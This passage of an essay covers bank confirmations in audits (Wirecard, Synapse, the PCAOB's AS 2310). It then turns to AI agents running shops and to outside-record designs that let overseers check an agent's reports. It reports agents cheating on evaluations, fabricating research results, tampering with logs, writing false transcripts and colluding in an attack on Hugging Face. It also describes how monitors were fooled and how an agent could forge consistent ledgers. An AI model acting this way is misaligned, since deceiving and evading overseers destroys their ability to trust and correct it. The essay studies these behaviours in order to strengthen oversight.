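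After the fraud, a committee of India's accountancy institute recommended that the central bank tell banks to send confirmations only to the auditor, according to TaxGuru's *ICAI recommends sending of Bank confirmation Letter directly to the Statutory Auditor*. That would make it harder for a company to substitute its own version of the reply. At Bank of Baroda, a direct request from the auditors would probably have exposed the false balance. But for the fixed deposits, true replies had already reached the auditors. They needed to ask the banks about the conflict, as NFA needed to when it received two balances for Peregrine in May 2011.

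### Wirecard and the trustee accounts

Wirecard reported large cash balances that it said trustees were holding on its behalf, in accounts the trustees controlled. In June 2020, banks named in the paperwork said the documents were false, and the company collapsed.

The PCAOB (2023) cites a Financial Times report from that month, headlined "EY failed to check Wirecard bank statements for 3 years." The PCAOB itself describes only a potential failure by EY, Wirecard's auditor, to confirm supposed balances directly with a bank in Singapore.

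A trustee makes it harder to decide whom the auditor should ask. The trustee can describe the arrangement, but the company chose him and may be paying him, so his answer is not independent. The bank holds the record, but it may treat only the trustee as its client and refuse to discuss the account with the company's auditor. To ask the bank directly, the auditor therefore needs consent from both the trustee and the company, and has to find the bank's contact details without help from either.

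Even a true balance from the bank might not be enough, because the bank may not know whose money the account holds. Suppose a trustee has €100 million in an account and tells each of two companies that it owns all of the money. Each company's auditor writes to the bank and receives a genuine confirmation of €100 million. The auditors would need to know whose money it is to detect the double claim. The acknowledgment letters that futures brokers must obtain reduce this problem.

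Wirecard's supposed accounts were simpler to disprove, because the banks rejected the documents themselves. Asking those banks directly in an earlier year would very likely have exposed the false paperwork.

### Synapse and the debts a bank cannot see

Synapse connected banks to the apps people used to deposit and spend money. A bank could hold money from many apps' customers in one pooled account, while a separate ledger recorded each person's share. After Synapse went bankrupt in 2024, the banks could state how much they held, but those balances did not show who owned the money or whether there was enough to repay everyone.

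As with a futures broker's pooled account, confirming the balance shows the assets but not the debts. Establishing the debts requires a complete and accurate list of customers and what each is owed.

The invented example below has two apps, two banks and a middleman who keeps the ledger. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed to App 1's customers, according to the ledger | 40 | 10 | 50 |
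| Owed to App 2's customers, according to the ledger | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total owed** | **70** | **30** | **100** |
| Balance confirmed by the bank | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| **Shortfall** | **10** | **0** | **10** |

Both banks have answered truthfully, and the total shows that $10 million is missing. If each bank pays only the customers the ledger assigns to it, Bank A can pay about 86 cents on the dollar and Bank B can pay in full. App 2's customers lose about $4.3 million.

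Suppose the ledger is wrong, and $10 million that it assigns to App 2's customers at Bank A belongs at Bank B. Bank A then has exactly enough, and Bank B owes $40 million but holds only $30 million. App 2's customers lose $7.5 million instead. The banks' balances are the same in both cases, so reading them directly from the banks cannot show which loss is correct. A court or bankruptcy trustee would first have to work out which ledger is correct.

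The middleman could also leave $10 million of customers' claims off the ledger. The ledger would then show a total of $90 million owed, and the banks would confirm that amount. This resembles a futures broker that understates what it owes, but an omission is harder to find than a wrong balance. An auditor who writes to the customers on the ledger can learn that some of their balances are wrong, but she will not know to write to a customer whose name is missing.

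To find missing customers, she has to start from a record outside the ledger. She could choose incoming payments from the banks' statements, identify who sent them and check that the ledger credits each sender. She could also compare the ledger with each app's customer list. These tests take more work than asking for a balance, and old errors may be hard to trace if money has since moved between several banks.

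Asking customers has also become less practical. The PCAOB (2023) notes that auditors of financial institutions once commonly confirmed deposits with customers, but customers now worry that such letters are attempts to steal their information. Many financial institutions tell customers not to answer unsolicited messages about their accounts, so customers may mistake a genuine auditor's request for fraud.

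### The FDIC's proposed record-keeping rule

In September 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, proposed that banks keep better records of who owns the money in such pools. The records would have to identify each owner and their balance, according to American Banker. The proposal covered custodial accounts with "transactional features," meaning pooled accounts from which customers can make payments or transfers.

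The FDIC's immediate concern was insurance. If a bank fails, the agency has to determine whose deposits it insures and pay those depositors quickly. The stated purpose of the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024) was to help it do this "as soon as possible." The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said the rapid growth and complexity of these arrangements made the rule "necessary and past due."

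The records would also help if a company connected to a healthy bank collapsed. Davis Polk's *FDIC proposes to strengthen custodial deposit account recordkeeping in bank-fintech partnerships* (2024) describes the proposal's aim as letting banks and the FDIC quickly establish each owner's share after a bank, an app company or another service provider fails. Customers would then be less likely to depend on records that only the failed company could interpret.

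Critics objected to the cost. Sidley's *Banking and Financial Services Update* (2024) argued that the FDIC had probably "dramatically underestimated" the burden, and that much of it would likely fall on the companies that deal with customers directly. This is plausible because those companies know who the customers are, and the bank may not.

The same fact limits what the rule could achieve. If a bank only stores the names and balances that a middleman sends, it has a copy of the middleman's ledger with the same omissions. That copy would still be useful if the middleman closed down or later altered its records. To make it an independent check, the bank would have to compare it with payments and the apps' records as the data arrived, before errors accumulated.

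The change of administration in 2025 left the FDIC's custodial account proposal in doubt. By March, the FDIC had withdrawn its proposals on brokered deposits, corporate governance and changes in the control of banks. It had not withdrawn the custodial account proposal or said what it would do with it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). The proposal was still pending then, so it imposed no duties on banks.

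### What AS 2310 requires

AS 2310, the PCAOB's standard on confirmations, applies to audits conducted under the board's standards, including those of companies listed on US exchanges. The board adopted a new version on September 28, 2023, and the SEC approved it that December. The new version applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB.

Confirmation rules in the United States date from 1939, when the accountancy profession required auditors to confirm directly with customers what they owed. The requirement followed a fraud in which the drug company McKesson & Robbins reported fictitious inventory and customer debts. The PCAOB's old standard kept a version of this rule but did not require auditors to confirm cash. Many large audit firms recommended or required cash confirmations anyway.

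The new version, AS 2310, adds a requirement for cash. An auditor has to confirm cash held by third parties or obtain reliable evidence by looking directly at information that a "knowledgeable external source" maintains. The PCAOB gave recent frauds as a reason for the change, citing Wirecard and a Mexican homebuilder whose auditors, according to the SEC, had failed to properly evaluate replies about its cash.

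The auditor must also keep control of the process by choosing what to confirm, sending the request and receiving the reply, whether by post, email or an electronic service. The old standard already required this control, and Satyam's auditors broke that requirement. The new standard states each duty more explicitly, but unless her firm or an inspector checks, an auditor is just as likely to let a client post her letters as she was under the old one.

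PCAOB inspectors had found many such lapses in the years before the change. Auditors at both large and small firms had let company staff send or receive confirmations. Some had not considered checking where electronic replies came from. Others had relied too heavily on negative confirmations, which ask recipients to reply only if they disagree with the figure.

A negative confirmation is particularly weak against someone who intercepts letters, because he can throw the request away and the auditor will take silence as agreement. If Peregrine's auditor had used one, Wasendorf would not have needed to forge anything. Under the new standard, auditors may use negative confirmations to support other tests, but not as sufficient evidence on their own.

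These rules allow auditors to use intermediaries such as Confirmation.com, and many US banks answer auditors only through one. An auditor who uses an intermediary remains responsible for controlling the confirmation process. Some auditors rely on another accountant's report on the intermediary's controls. The PCAOB can discipline an auditor who relies on an intermediary carelessly, even if it has no power over the intermediary. This partly addresses the worry that nobody supervised confirmation services.

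With direct access, an auditor can check cash by looking at the balance in the bank's own system, much as CFTC staff could have done with their login. She doesn't have to wait for a reply, no bank employee has to copy out the number, and the company cannot intercept the reply and replace it. But she has to be sure that the system belongs to the bank. If the client shows her a web page on his own computer, it may be a fake copy of the bank's site. She should reach the site through an address she found independently and use access that the bank recognizes.

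### The objections and the standards that differ

The profession mainly objected that the PCAOB was replacing judgment with a fixed rule. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents audit firms, complained that the proposal required auditors to confirm cash whatever the level of risk, with no way to overcome the presumption. Auditors normally put more effort into the accounts that seem most likely to be wrong, and they may learn little from a mandatory request to a reputable bank about a small balance.

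The PCAOB kept the requirement, with direct access as an alternative to confirmation. It said the final standard took account of risk and left room for new ways of gathering evidence. It also rejected complete alignment with other standards, saying its own approach best protected investors.

The Satyam case supports the PCAOB's position on cash. The auditors trusted the company because of its excellent reputation and, according to SEBI, never wrote to the branch that supposedly held most of the money in Satyam's current accounts. An auditor who judges risk by a client's reputation will rate a successful fraudster as low risk. Confirming a bank balance also costs little compared with the loss from missing a fraud.

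The case for a fixed rule is weaker for money that customers owe. Commenters from the audit profession pointed out that a hospital's auditor may never get an answer about payments due from Medicare, the US government's health insurance program. According to Thomson Reuters, the PCAOB responded by letting auditors skip the request and go straight to other tests if they determine that neither confirmation nor direct access is feasible. For example, they could look for the later payment on a bank statement. This is sensible as long as the statement comes from the bank, because Satyam forged statements to match its fake sales.

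The PCAOB never adopted an earlier proposal to revise the standard. Critics said in 2010 that it would produce many more confirmation requests without better evidence. The 2022 proposal drew 46 comment letters. When the SEC (2023) considered the final version, it received letters only from Deloitte, PwC and one individual. The smaller number suggests that few critics expected to stop the standard at that stage, though those who did not write may still have opposed it.

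The international standard, ISA 505, gives the auditor more discretion. It sets out how to carry out a confirmation but does not require one for every significant cash balance, so the auditor decides whether to use one based on the risks and the other evidence. IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310* noted that the international and Canadian standards remained unchanged after the PCAOB adopted its revision.

This difference matters for a company like Wirecard, because its securities were not registered with the SEC and the American standard would not have applied to it. ISA 505 requires auditors who use confirmations to keep control of them, and although it treats cash less strictly, auditors must still get enough evidence. But they can argue more easily under ISA 505 than under the American standard that documents from a trustee were sufficient and that they did not need to ask the bank.

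American private companies also fall under separate rules, set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The institute proposed revising its own rules on confirmations in February 2025. In April 2026, a practitioner guide in CalCPA (2026), the magazine of California's accountants, still described the revision as a proposal and advised firms to update their procedures.

It is early to judge whether AS 2310 has improved audits. For companies with calendar fiscal years, the first audit under the new version covered 2025, and auditors would normally have finished it in early 2026. When the PCAOB adopted the standard, it wrote that it did not expect the change to eliminate the failures its inspectors had been finding. A useful early sign of improvement would be fewer cases in which company staff handled the confirmation letters, because inspectors had already been recording that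 fault under the old version.

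## When the reporter is an AI system: what had been observed by 2026

Auditors and regulators designed these checks for companies run by people. By 2026 a few small businesses had handed some of their decisions and reporting to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

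Wasendorf's fraud needed false reports and a position that let him keep anyone from checking them. There is now a good deal of evidence that AI agents make false reports, but much less evidence of agents in a position like his.

### Shops and a café run by agents

In an early trial, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, called Claudius, lost money, let staff talk it into selling goods at a substantial loss, and claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

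The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

People still did a lot of the work. Claudius had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. When an employee proposed setting a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

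Andon Labs then tried a full-sized shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. About five months after the shop opened, Luna had $60,000 of the $100,000 left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. It is unclear whether Luna's budget covers the rent, which would come to $37,500 over five months.

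Luna's first dismissal of a worker suggests that humans do make decisions in these businesses, although one of the founders describes them as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store," with an AI that had a checklist.

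Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, hired two baristas for a café in Stockholm and brought in more than $4,000 in fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers.

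Most of what is known about these businesses comes from the companies that set them up. Andon Labs has been open about the failures, but it also has a product to promote. In September 2026 it began offering others the platform it uses to run its agents, including access to banking.

### Agents with access to bank accounts and ledgers

At least one company already relies on an AI agent for its daily financial report. Kubrio, a platform where children make films and games, has a single employee, its founder. Every morning an agent reviews balances, subscriptions, failed payments and refunds in the company's main account and sends him a report, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*. The payment company Stripe, which provides the account, now also lets agents settle invoices and move money. Kubrio's founder plans to use this but will still approve every payment. He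 can presumably also open the account himself, so he could detect a false balance by checking it.

Bank of Bots offers accounts and loans to AI agents as its primary customers. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* recounts the company's announcement of a loan that an agent applied for, signed and received with no person involved at the time, although a human operator had passed the identity check beforehand. This is the company's own account of a single loan, so it shows that such an arrangement is possible but not that it is common.

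Agents also make many bookkeeping mistakes. Chun, the finance chief of the accounting software company DualEntry, reports a test of 19 models on 101 tasks such as reconciling a bank statement and closing the month's books. The best model scored 79.2 percent, while the much older GPT-4 scored 39.8 percent. If a month's accounts depended on five such tasks and the errors were independent, the best model would get all five right about 31 percent of the time. DualEntry sells software meant to fix this problem. Developers have released stronger models since the test, so the newest ones would probably score higher.

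Another test, FinBalance, asked models to turn source documents into ledger entries and then into a balance sheet. The balance sheets the models reported often differed from the ones their own entries produced, according to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*. An examiner would catch an agent with this mismatch much more easily than Peregrine, whose false records agreed with one another.

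The agent acting as chief executive of Anthropic's shop made a mistake of this kind. It reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 remaining. The correct remainder is $12,350.80. Nobody gained from the $63.55 error, and anyone could find it by subtracting the revenue from the target.

### Error, reward-seeking and deception

A wrong sum like that is an error, a false statement that serves no purpose. In reward-seeking, a model produces whatever earns a reward without doing the work. It can learn to do this because developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests or satisfying users. Deliberate deception means presenting something false so that a person will believe it, or hiding evidence that would expose it. A model that cheats to pass a test may also hide the cheating, so one incident can involve both reward-seeking and deception.

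Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop does not sell tea. This was probably an error, because the claim was easy to check and gained Luna nothing. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara*, relaying an NBC News interview, says Luna later described itself as prone to inventing plausible details in interviews. Luna's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because it came from the same system that made the false claim.

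The evidence of reward-seeking is stronger. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Someone who counted every task the model appeared to finish would therefore have overestimated its ability more than twentyfold.

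OpenAI's own *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, also acknowledged cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results," as quoted by R&D World. A fabricated result resembles Wasendorf's forged bank statements more than a wrong sum does, because a reader may rely on it as evidence.

The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring system accept it and tried to tamper with logs.

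According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were false.

OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Either aim would be reward-seeking, but the false transcripts and the attempts to alter logs look more like concealment. An overseer who finds a false record may therefore have to act before anyone knows why the agent produced it.

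URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's work, says that about 25 of 44 incidents involved deception and that five could have fooled a user even on closer review. In one case, an agent reasoned about how a human would review its work and widened a margin of error to make a cheated answer look plausible. Wasendorf likewise sent auditors the figures they expected. These second-hand counts cover only detected incidents, so they don't measure how often agents deceive people in ordinary work.

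The investigators also depended on OpenAI for much of their evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June report. In August the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They wrote in the opening statement of beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they noted. That is useful assurance about the edits, but it does not cover evidence the investigators never saw.

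### How an AI reporter compares with Wasendorf

No agent in these trials sustained a financial fraud like Peregrine's, so the comparison below is an inference from how agents behaved in much smaller or different settings.

Forgery would take an AI agent less effort than it took Wasendorf. He made each false bank statement by hand, while an agent can write an invoice, an email and a ledger entry in seconds. In the invented example below, an agent running a shop reports a $10,000 sale that never happened.

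| Evidence of the sale | Who controls it | Would it expose the false report? |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | The agent | No |
| Invoice | The agent | No |
| Customer's email placing the order | The agent, if it runs the mailbox | Only if the overseer contacts the customer independently |
| Stock left on the shelves | The clerk who counts it | Yes, if the goods are still there |
| Payment received | The bank | Yes, if the overseer asks the bank |

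The first three records can agree perfectly without being accurate. Overseers have an advantage for now, because models in FinBalance often failed to make even their honest records consistent. That advantage will probably shrink as models get better at accounting.

An agent may also control more of an organization's communications than Wasendorf did. His post office box received only letters, while Luna runs its shop through email, a telephone line, security cameras and a payment card. If an auditor wrote to such a shop to ask about a balance, the agent could read the message and reply.

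The overseer also has an advantage here because the agent does not own the accounts. Nobody at Peregrine could overrule Wasendorf, but a business using Stripe can decide which accounts its agent sees and whether it can move money, and can presumably withdraw that permission. This protection is weaker if the person setting the permissions wants the false report as much as Wasendorf did.

An agent-run business may have fewer people who could notice something wrong. Peregrine had an honest compliance officer whose request revealed the true balance in 2011, while Kubrio has only its founder. A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person if it runs on the same model as the first. In Anthropic's shop, the chief executive agent refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic noted that the two agents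 shared many blind spots.

Having many agents does not solve this problem either. In the July incident, about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but that does not mean they reported it. The human baristas in the Stockholm café were more useful, because they could see the eggs and had no reason to hide them.

Logs are potentially the overseer's greatest advantage. Investigators had to reconstruct Wasendorf's fraud afterwards, but developers can record an agent's messages, its use of tools and often the reasoning it writes before acting. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described an exercise in which a researcher playing an AI model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find such an evasion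 very hard.

The July incident makes that conclusion less comforting because the agents worked on their cheating for days, and having records did not stop them in time. If 7 percent of all transcripts were false, a random sample of 50 would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one false transcript. But the examiner would still have to recognize it, and for that she would need another record to compare it with, such as one the agents could not alter.

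Written reasoning may also become less informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR was reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse because OpenAI had detected and disclosed the model's overt cheating. But Apollo Research, another safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it was being tested far less often than the previous model did. It may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized them without writing so. If it recognized them without writing so, its written reasoning would be a less reliable guide to its behavior.

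An overseer can also give a copy of an agent the same task and compare the reports, which nobody could do with Wasendorf. But many businesses may use the same model, and a fault in it could produce similar false reports at many companies at once.

### Are ordinary controls enough?

Sceptics can fairly say that AI-run organizations remain hypothetical. SFGate's reporter complained that Luna still needs people to "rubber stamp" its decisions, and the dismissal supports this. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) write in *CEO-Bench* that agents are becoming proficient at short, isolated tasks, but that the skills needed for longer work under uncertainty remain largely untested.

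In *YC-Bench*, a simulation in which agents run a start-up, only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. According to the paper, 47 percent of the bankruptcies happened because agents failed to detect hostile clients. But the best model finished with an average of $1.27 million, so most models' weak results are a poor guide to what the strongest can do.

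Human approval is also partly a choice, and people can remove it before agents have become reliable. Anthropic reports that in another of its experiments, agents bought and sold employees' real belongings without asking the owners to approve the deals. The sums were presumably small, and the employees had agreed to take part.

The sceptics are right that none of these businesses fully met the definition of an AI-run organization, in which AI systems make most of the decisions and people rely on their reports. But an agent can mislead people without running the whole organization. Kubrio's founder already reads an agent's account of his company's money each morning, and a model has given OpenAI's researchers fabricated results.

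A second objection is that existing accounting controls can handle these reports. Whether a person or an AI system keeps the books, a company can compare its ledger with the bank's records, hire an auditor and require a person to approve payments. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, DualEntry's co-founder Santiago Nestares says that finance "runs on validated records" and warns that errors can spread without controls. Anthropic's experience supports him, since forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most helpful changes.

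This objection is largely right about money, as long as the bank's record reaches the person checking it without passing through the agent. Otherwise the controls can fail as Peregrine's did. Payment approvals have a similar weakness if the approver sees only the agent's description of what each payment is for.

Accounting controls are less useful for checking reports about work. A bank can confirm whether a customer paid, but not whether an agent really ran an experiment or passed a test honestly. The only detailed record of that work may be a log that the agent could alter.

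## Direct channels for overseeing an AI-run organization

An AI agent that keeps a company's books can also forge the documents behind them, so the people who rely on its reports need some records that reach them without passing through the agent. US futures regulators set up such a channel for brokers' cash after Peregrine failed. The design below extrapolates from the financial cases to an AI-run organization, and the trading company is invented. The laws and pledges at the end are real, and governments and AI companies had adopted or announced them by the autumn of 2026.

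### What the financial cases imply

The overseer is whoever relies on the organization's reports and can act on what she finds. She may be an owner, a lender, a regulator or someone working for one of them.

The overseer of an AI-run company should find the record-holder's address without the company's help, because Wasendorf's post office box deceived auditors only as long as they took the bank's address from his documents. In the futures industry, the depository now identifies itself to the regulator. It submits its contact details, the broker's name, the account numbers and the signed letter through the CFTC's online form, *Depository or Fund Manager Filing of Acknowledgment Letters*. The overseer could start from a public register of licensed banks. She should not follow a link in the company's email, because an agent that can write software can probably also build a convincing copy of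 a bank's website.

The bank's permission to answer an overseer should be a condition of opening the account, and whoever reports the balances should be unable to withdraw it. The standard acknowledgment letter published by the CFTC achieves this for brokers. It still binds both parties if either changes its name, and on segregation matters it overrides any other agreement between them about the account. A private instruction not to confirm balances, like Wasendorf's, would not override it. At an AI-run company, the agent may hold a bank login that lets it change the account's settings as well as pay bills, so the permission has to be kept where that login can't change it.

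Records should arrive on a schedule, so the reporter cannot choose a convenient date or prepare for a question. A missing record should raise an alert just as a wrong balance does. Otherwise an agent could benefit from blocking a delivery, and nobody would find out that a reported account had never existed.

The comparison should run on a system that the organization's agents cannot reach, because an agent that could edit the comparison software would not need to forge anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked for days to make a scoring system accept their cheating. The agents also shouldn't know the alert threshold, since they could keep each false entry below it. Forty false sales of $900 would each fall below a $1,000 threshold but add up to $36,000, so the software should compare running totals as well as single entries.

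Finally, the reporter's explanation for a difference may be true, but the overseer should close the alert only when the record-holder confirms it. In 2011, NFA accepted Wasendorf's "corrected" balance, which delayed discovery of the fraud by fourteen months. Requiring the record-holder's confirmation goes further than the follow-up that the CFTC describes for the daily balance feed.

### A trading company with four record-holders

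Suppose a company buys bicycle parts from wholesalers and sells them online. AI agents choose the stock, set the prices, pay the suppliers, keep the ledger and write a weekly report for the company's three investors. The investors hire an outside firm, the monitor, to check the report. Two banks, a payment processor (which handles customers' card payments) and a payroll provider send their records directly to the monitor.

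| Record-holder | What it sends the monitor | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A, which receives the sales income | Closing balance and total received from each payer | Every business day |
| Bank B, which pays suppliers and wages | Closing balance and total paid to each recipient | Every business day |
| Payment processor | Card sales, refunds, fees, payouts to Bank A and money it still holds | Every business day |
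| Payroll provider | Number of people paid, total wages and amount drawn from Bank B | Every second Friday |

The records overlap on purpose, so that a false figure from one record-holder would usually conflict with another's. The processor's payouts should equal the money Bank A receives from it, and the payroll provider's total should equal what leaves Bank B.

One Monday, the monitor's software compares the agents' report for the previous week with these records:

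| Previous week | Agents' report | Outside records |
|---|---|---|
| Card sales after refunds and fees | $180,000 | $140,000 |
| Payouts from the processor to Bank A | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Increase in money the processor still holds | $40,000 | $0 |
| Wages drawn from Bank B | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cash in both banks on Friday | $410,000 | $410,000 |

Both banks agree with the report, so an overseer who checked only the cash would find nothing wrong. The processor's record exposes the difference. Every dollar of card sales, after refunds and fees, either goes to Bank A or stays with the processor for a while. If *S* is the week's net sales, *P* the payouts and *R* the money the processor holds, then

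*S* = *P* + the change in *R*.

The agents' figures satisfy this equation (180,000 = 140,000 + 40,000), and so do the processor's (140,000 = 140,000 + 0). The monitor therefore can't tell from the arithmetic which figures are right, and has to find out whether the processor is holding $40,000.

An employee of the monitor first asks the company for an explanation, because a true one would save time. An agent replies that the processor is holding the money as a reserve against refunds, and attaches a letter from the processor saying so. Processors sometimes hold such reserves, but the alert stays open.

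She then calls the processor at the number it gave the monitor when it first connected its records. A clerk there looks up the account, finds no reserve and says the processor never sent the letter. The company has no other account with the processor. The employee also checks whether either bank received money from a different processor, which could explain the extra sales, but neither had.

By afternoon she knows that the processor does not hold the $40,000 and that the letter is false. She doesn't know whether an agent forged it or an outsider fooled the agent, but she can act without knowing. She calls one of the investors on a number she already had, because the agents read the company's email. He suspends the agents' authority to make payments and has someone copy the logs before anything can change them.

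If the agent's explanation had been true, the clerk would have confirmed the reserve, and the processor's next daily record would have shown $40,000 held. The employee could then have closed the alert based on the processor's confirmation.

The same records would miss other kinds of fraud. An agent could add an invented worker to the payroll, and the payroll provider would pay the wages and report them accurately. Bank B's record would match, although the money had gone to an accomplice. To detect this, the monitor would have to phone or meet some of the people on the payroll. An agent could also invent a $40,000 sale to a shop that has 60 days to pay. None of the four record-holders would know the sale was false until the payment failed to arrive.

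### Other outside records

A carrier could cast doubt on that sale much sooner by showing that it had delivered nothing to the shop. Many organizations leave similar evidence with outsiders who don't help write their reports.

| Record | Claim it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tax filings held by the tax authority | The company told investors and the tax authority the same sales and wages | Whether either figure is true |
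| Electricity meter read by the utility | A workshop or computer room was running | What it was making or computing |
| Delivery records kept by the carrier | Parcels reached a customer on the stated date | What the parcels contained |
| Bills from a cloud company, which rents out computers | An experiment used as much computing as the agent claimed | Whether the agent reported the result honestly |

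Tax filings are the weakest of these channels because the company writes them. They help mainly because a company that declares a false profit for tax has to pay tax on it, so a dishonest company may report a lower profit to the tax authority than to investors. Satyam's investors would have learned more from its bank than from its tax filings.

Cloud bills are most useful for checking reports about research, which a bank cannot check. Suppose an agent reports that it ran an experiment on 64 chips for 100 hours, or 6,400 chip-hours, but the cloud company billed for only 900. The experiment cannot have run there as described. If the chips are in the organization's own building and each draws about one kilowatt with its cooling, the full run would need about 6,400 kilowatt-hours, and an electricity meter reading well below that could also rule it out. A matching bill would be much weaker evidence,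 since the agent could have used the 6,400 chip-hours on something else.

### Three legal routes to the records

The acknowledgment letter is the strongest route because a futures broker may not legally keep customers' money at a bank that hasn't signed one, so it can't lawfully avoid questions by moving the money. The letter also addresses a bank's fear of giving a client's information to an impostor. Under the CFTC's wording, the broker agrees not to hold the bank responsible for replying if the bank followed its usual procedures for checking who was asking.

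This protection covers only requests from the CFTC and the broker's self-regulator about accounts that hold customers' money. An investor in the bicycle company could copy the rule's wording but couldn't impose the sanction behind it. To extend the protection, a legislature or regulator would have to bar some class of AI-run organizations from using any bank, processor or payroll provider that had not agreed to answer the overseer. That seems reasonable for an organization that holds the public's money but excessive for a small shop.

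Open banking requires less negotiation. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive and the UK regulations that implemented it, a person or business can let a licensed company read their payment accounts through a secure connection to the bank. An overseer using such a company would get balances and transactions from the bank itself.

But the customer controls the permission and can withdraw it, and in the EU generally has to log in again every 180 days to keep the connection open. If the agent holds the login, it decides whether the overseer keeps access. Open banking therefore passes the test of directness but not the test of permission. An investor could partly fix this by treating any lapse in access as a warning, so that the agent could not cut the connection unnoticed.

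US law gives a company less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in 2024 that let people share their account data for up to a year at a time and revoke permission earlier. The rule covered consumers' accounts rather than companies', and the bureau began reconsidering it in 2025. An American trading company would depend on the connection its bank chose to offer.

The third route is a contract among the overseer, the company and the record-holder. US commercial law has a close model for bank accounts. A lender that takes an account as security can sign an agreement under which the bank follows the lender's instructions about the money without further consent from the borrower. A contract that only let the overseer receive information would require less of the bank. It should bar the company from ending the permission without the overseer's written consent.

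Anyone can sign a contract, including a carrier or a cloud company, but it binds only those who sign. A large payment processor may refuse to change its standard terms for a small customer, and an agent could breach the agreement by opening an account elsewhere. The overseer could sue, but by then the money might be gone. For a private company, a contract that names every permitted account is still probably the best of the three routes, with open banking as a stopgap where a European or British bank won't sign.

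### Objections

None of these routes covers an account the overseer doesn't know about. If some of the bicycle company's customers pay into a hidden account and the agents leave those sales out of the ledger, every declared record will agree with the report. The overseer can make this harder by asking each bank for all accounts in the company's name, looking for transfers to unfamiliar accounts, and buying something from the company to see where her payment goes. A hidden account that receives money only from a few cooperative customers could still go undetected. Hidden debts are no easier to find, as in the Parmalat case.

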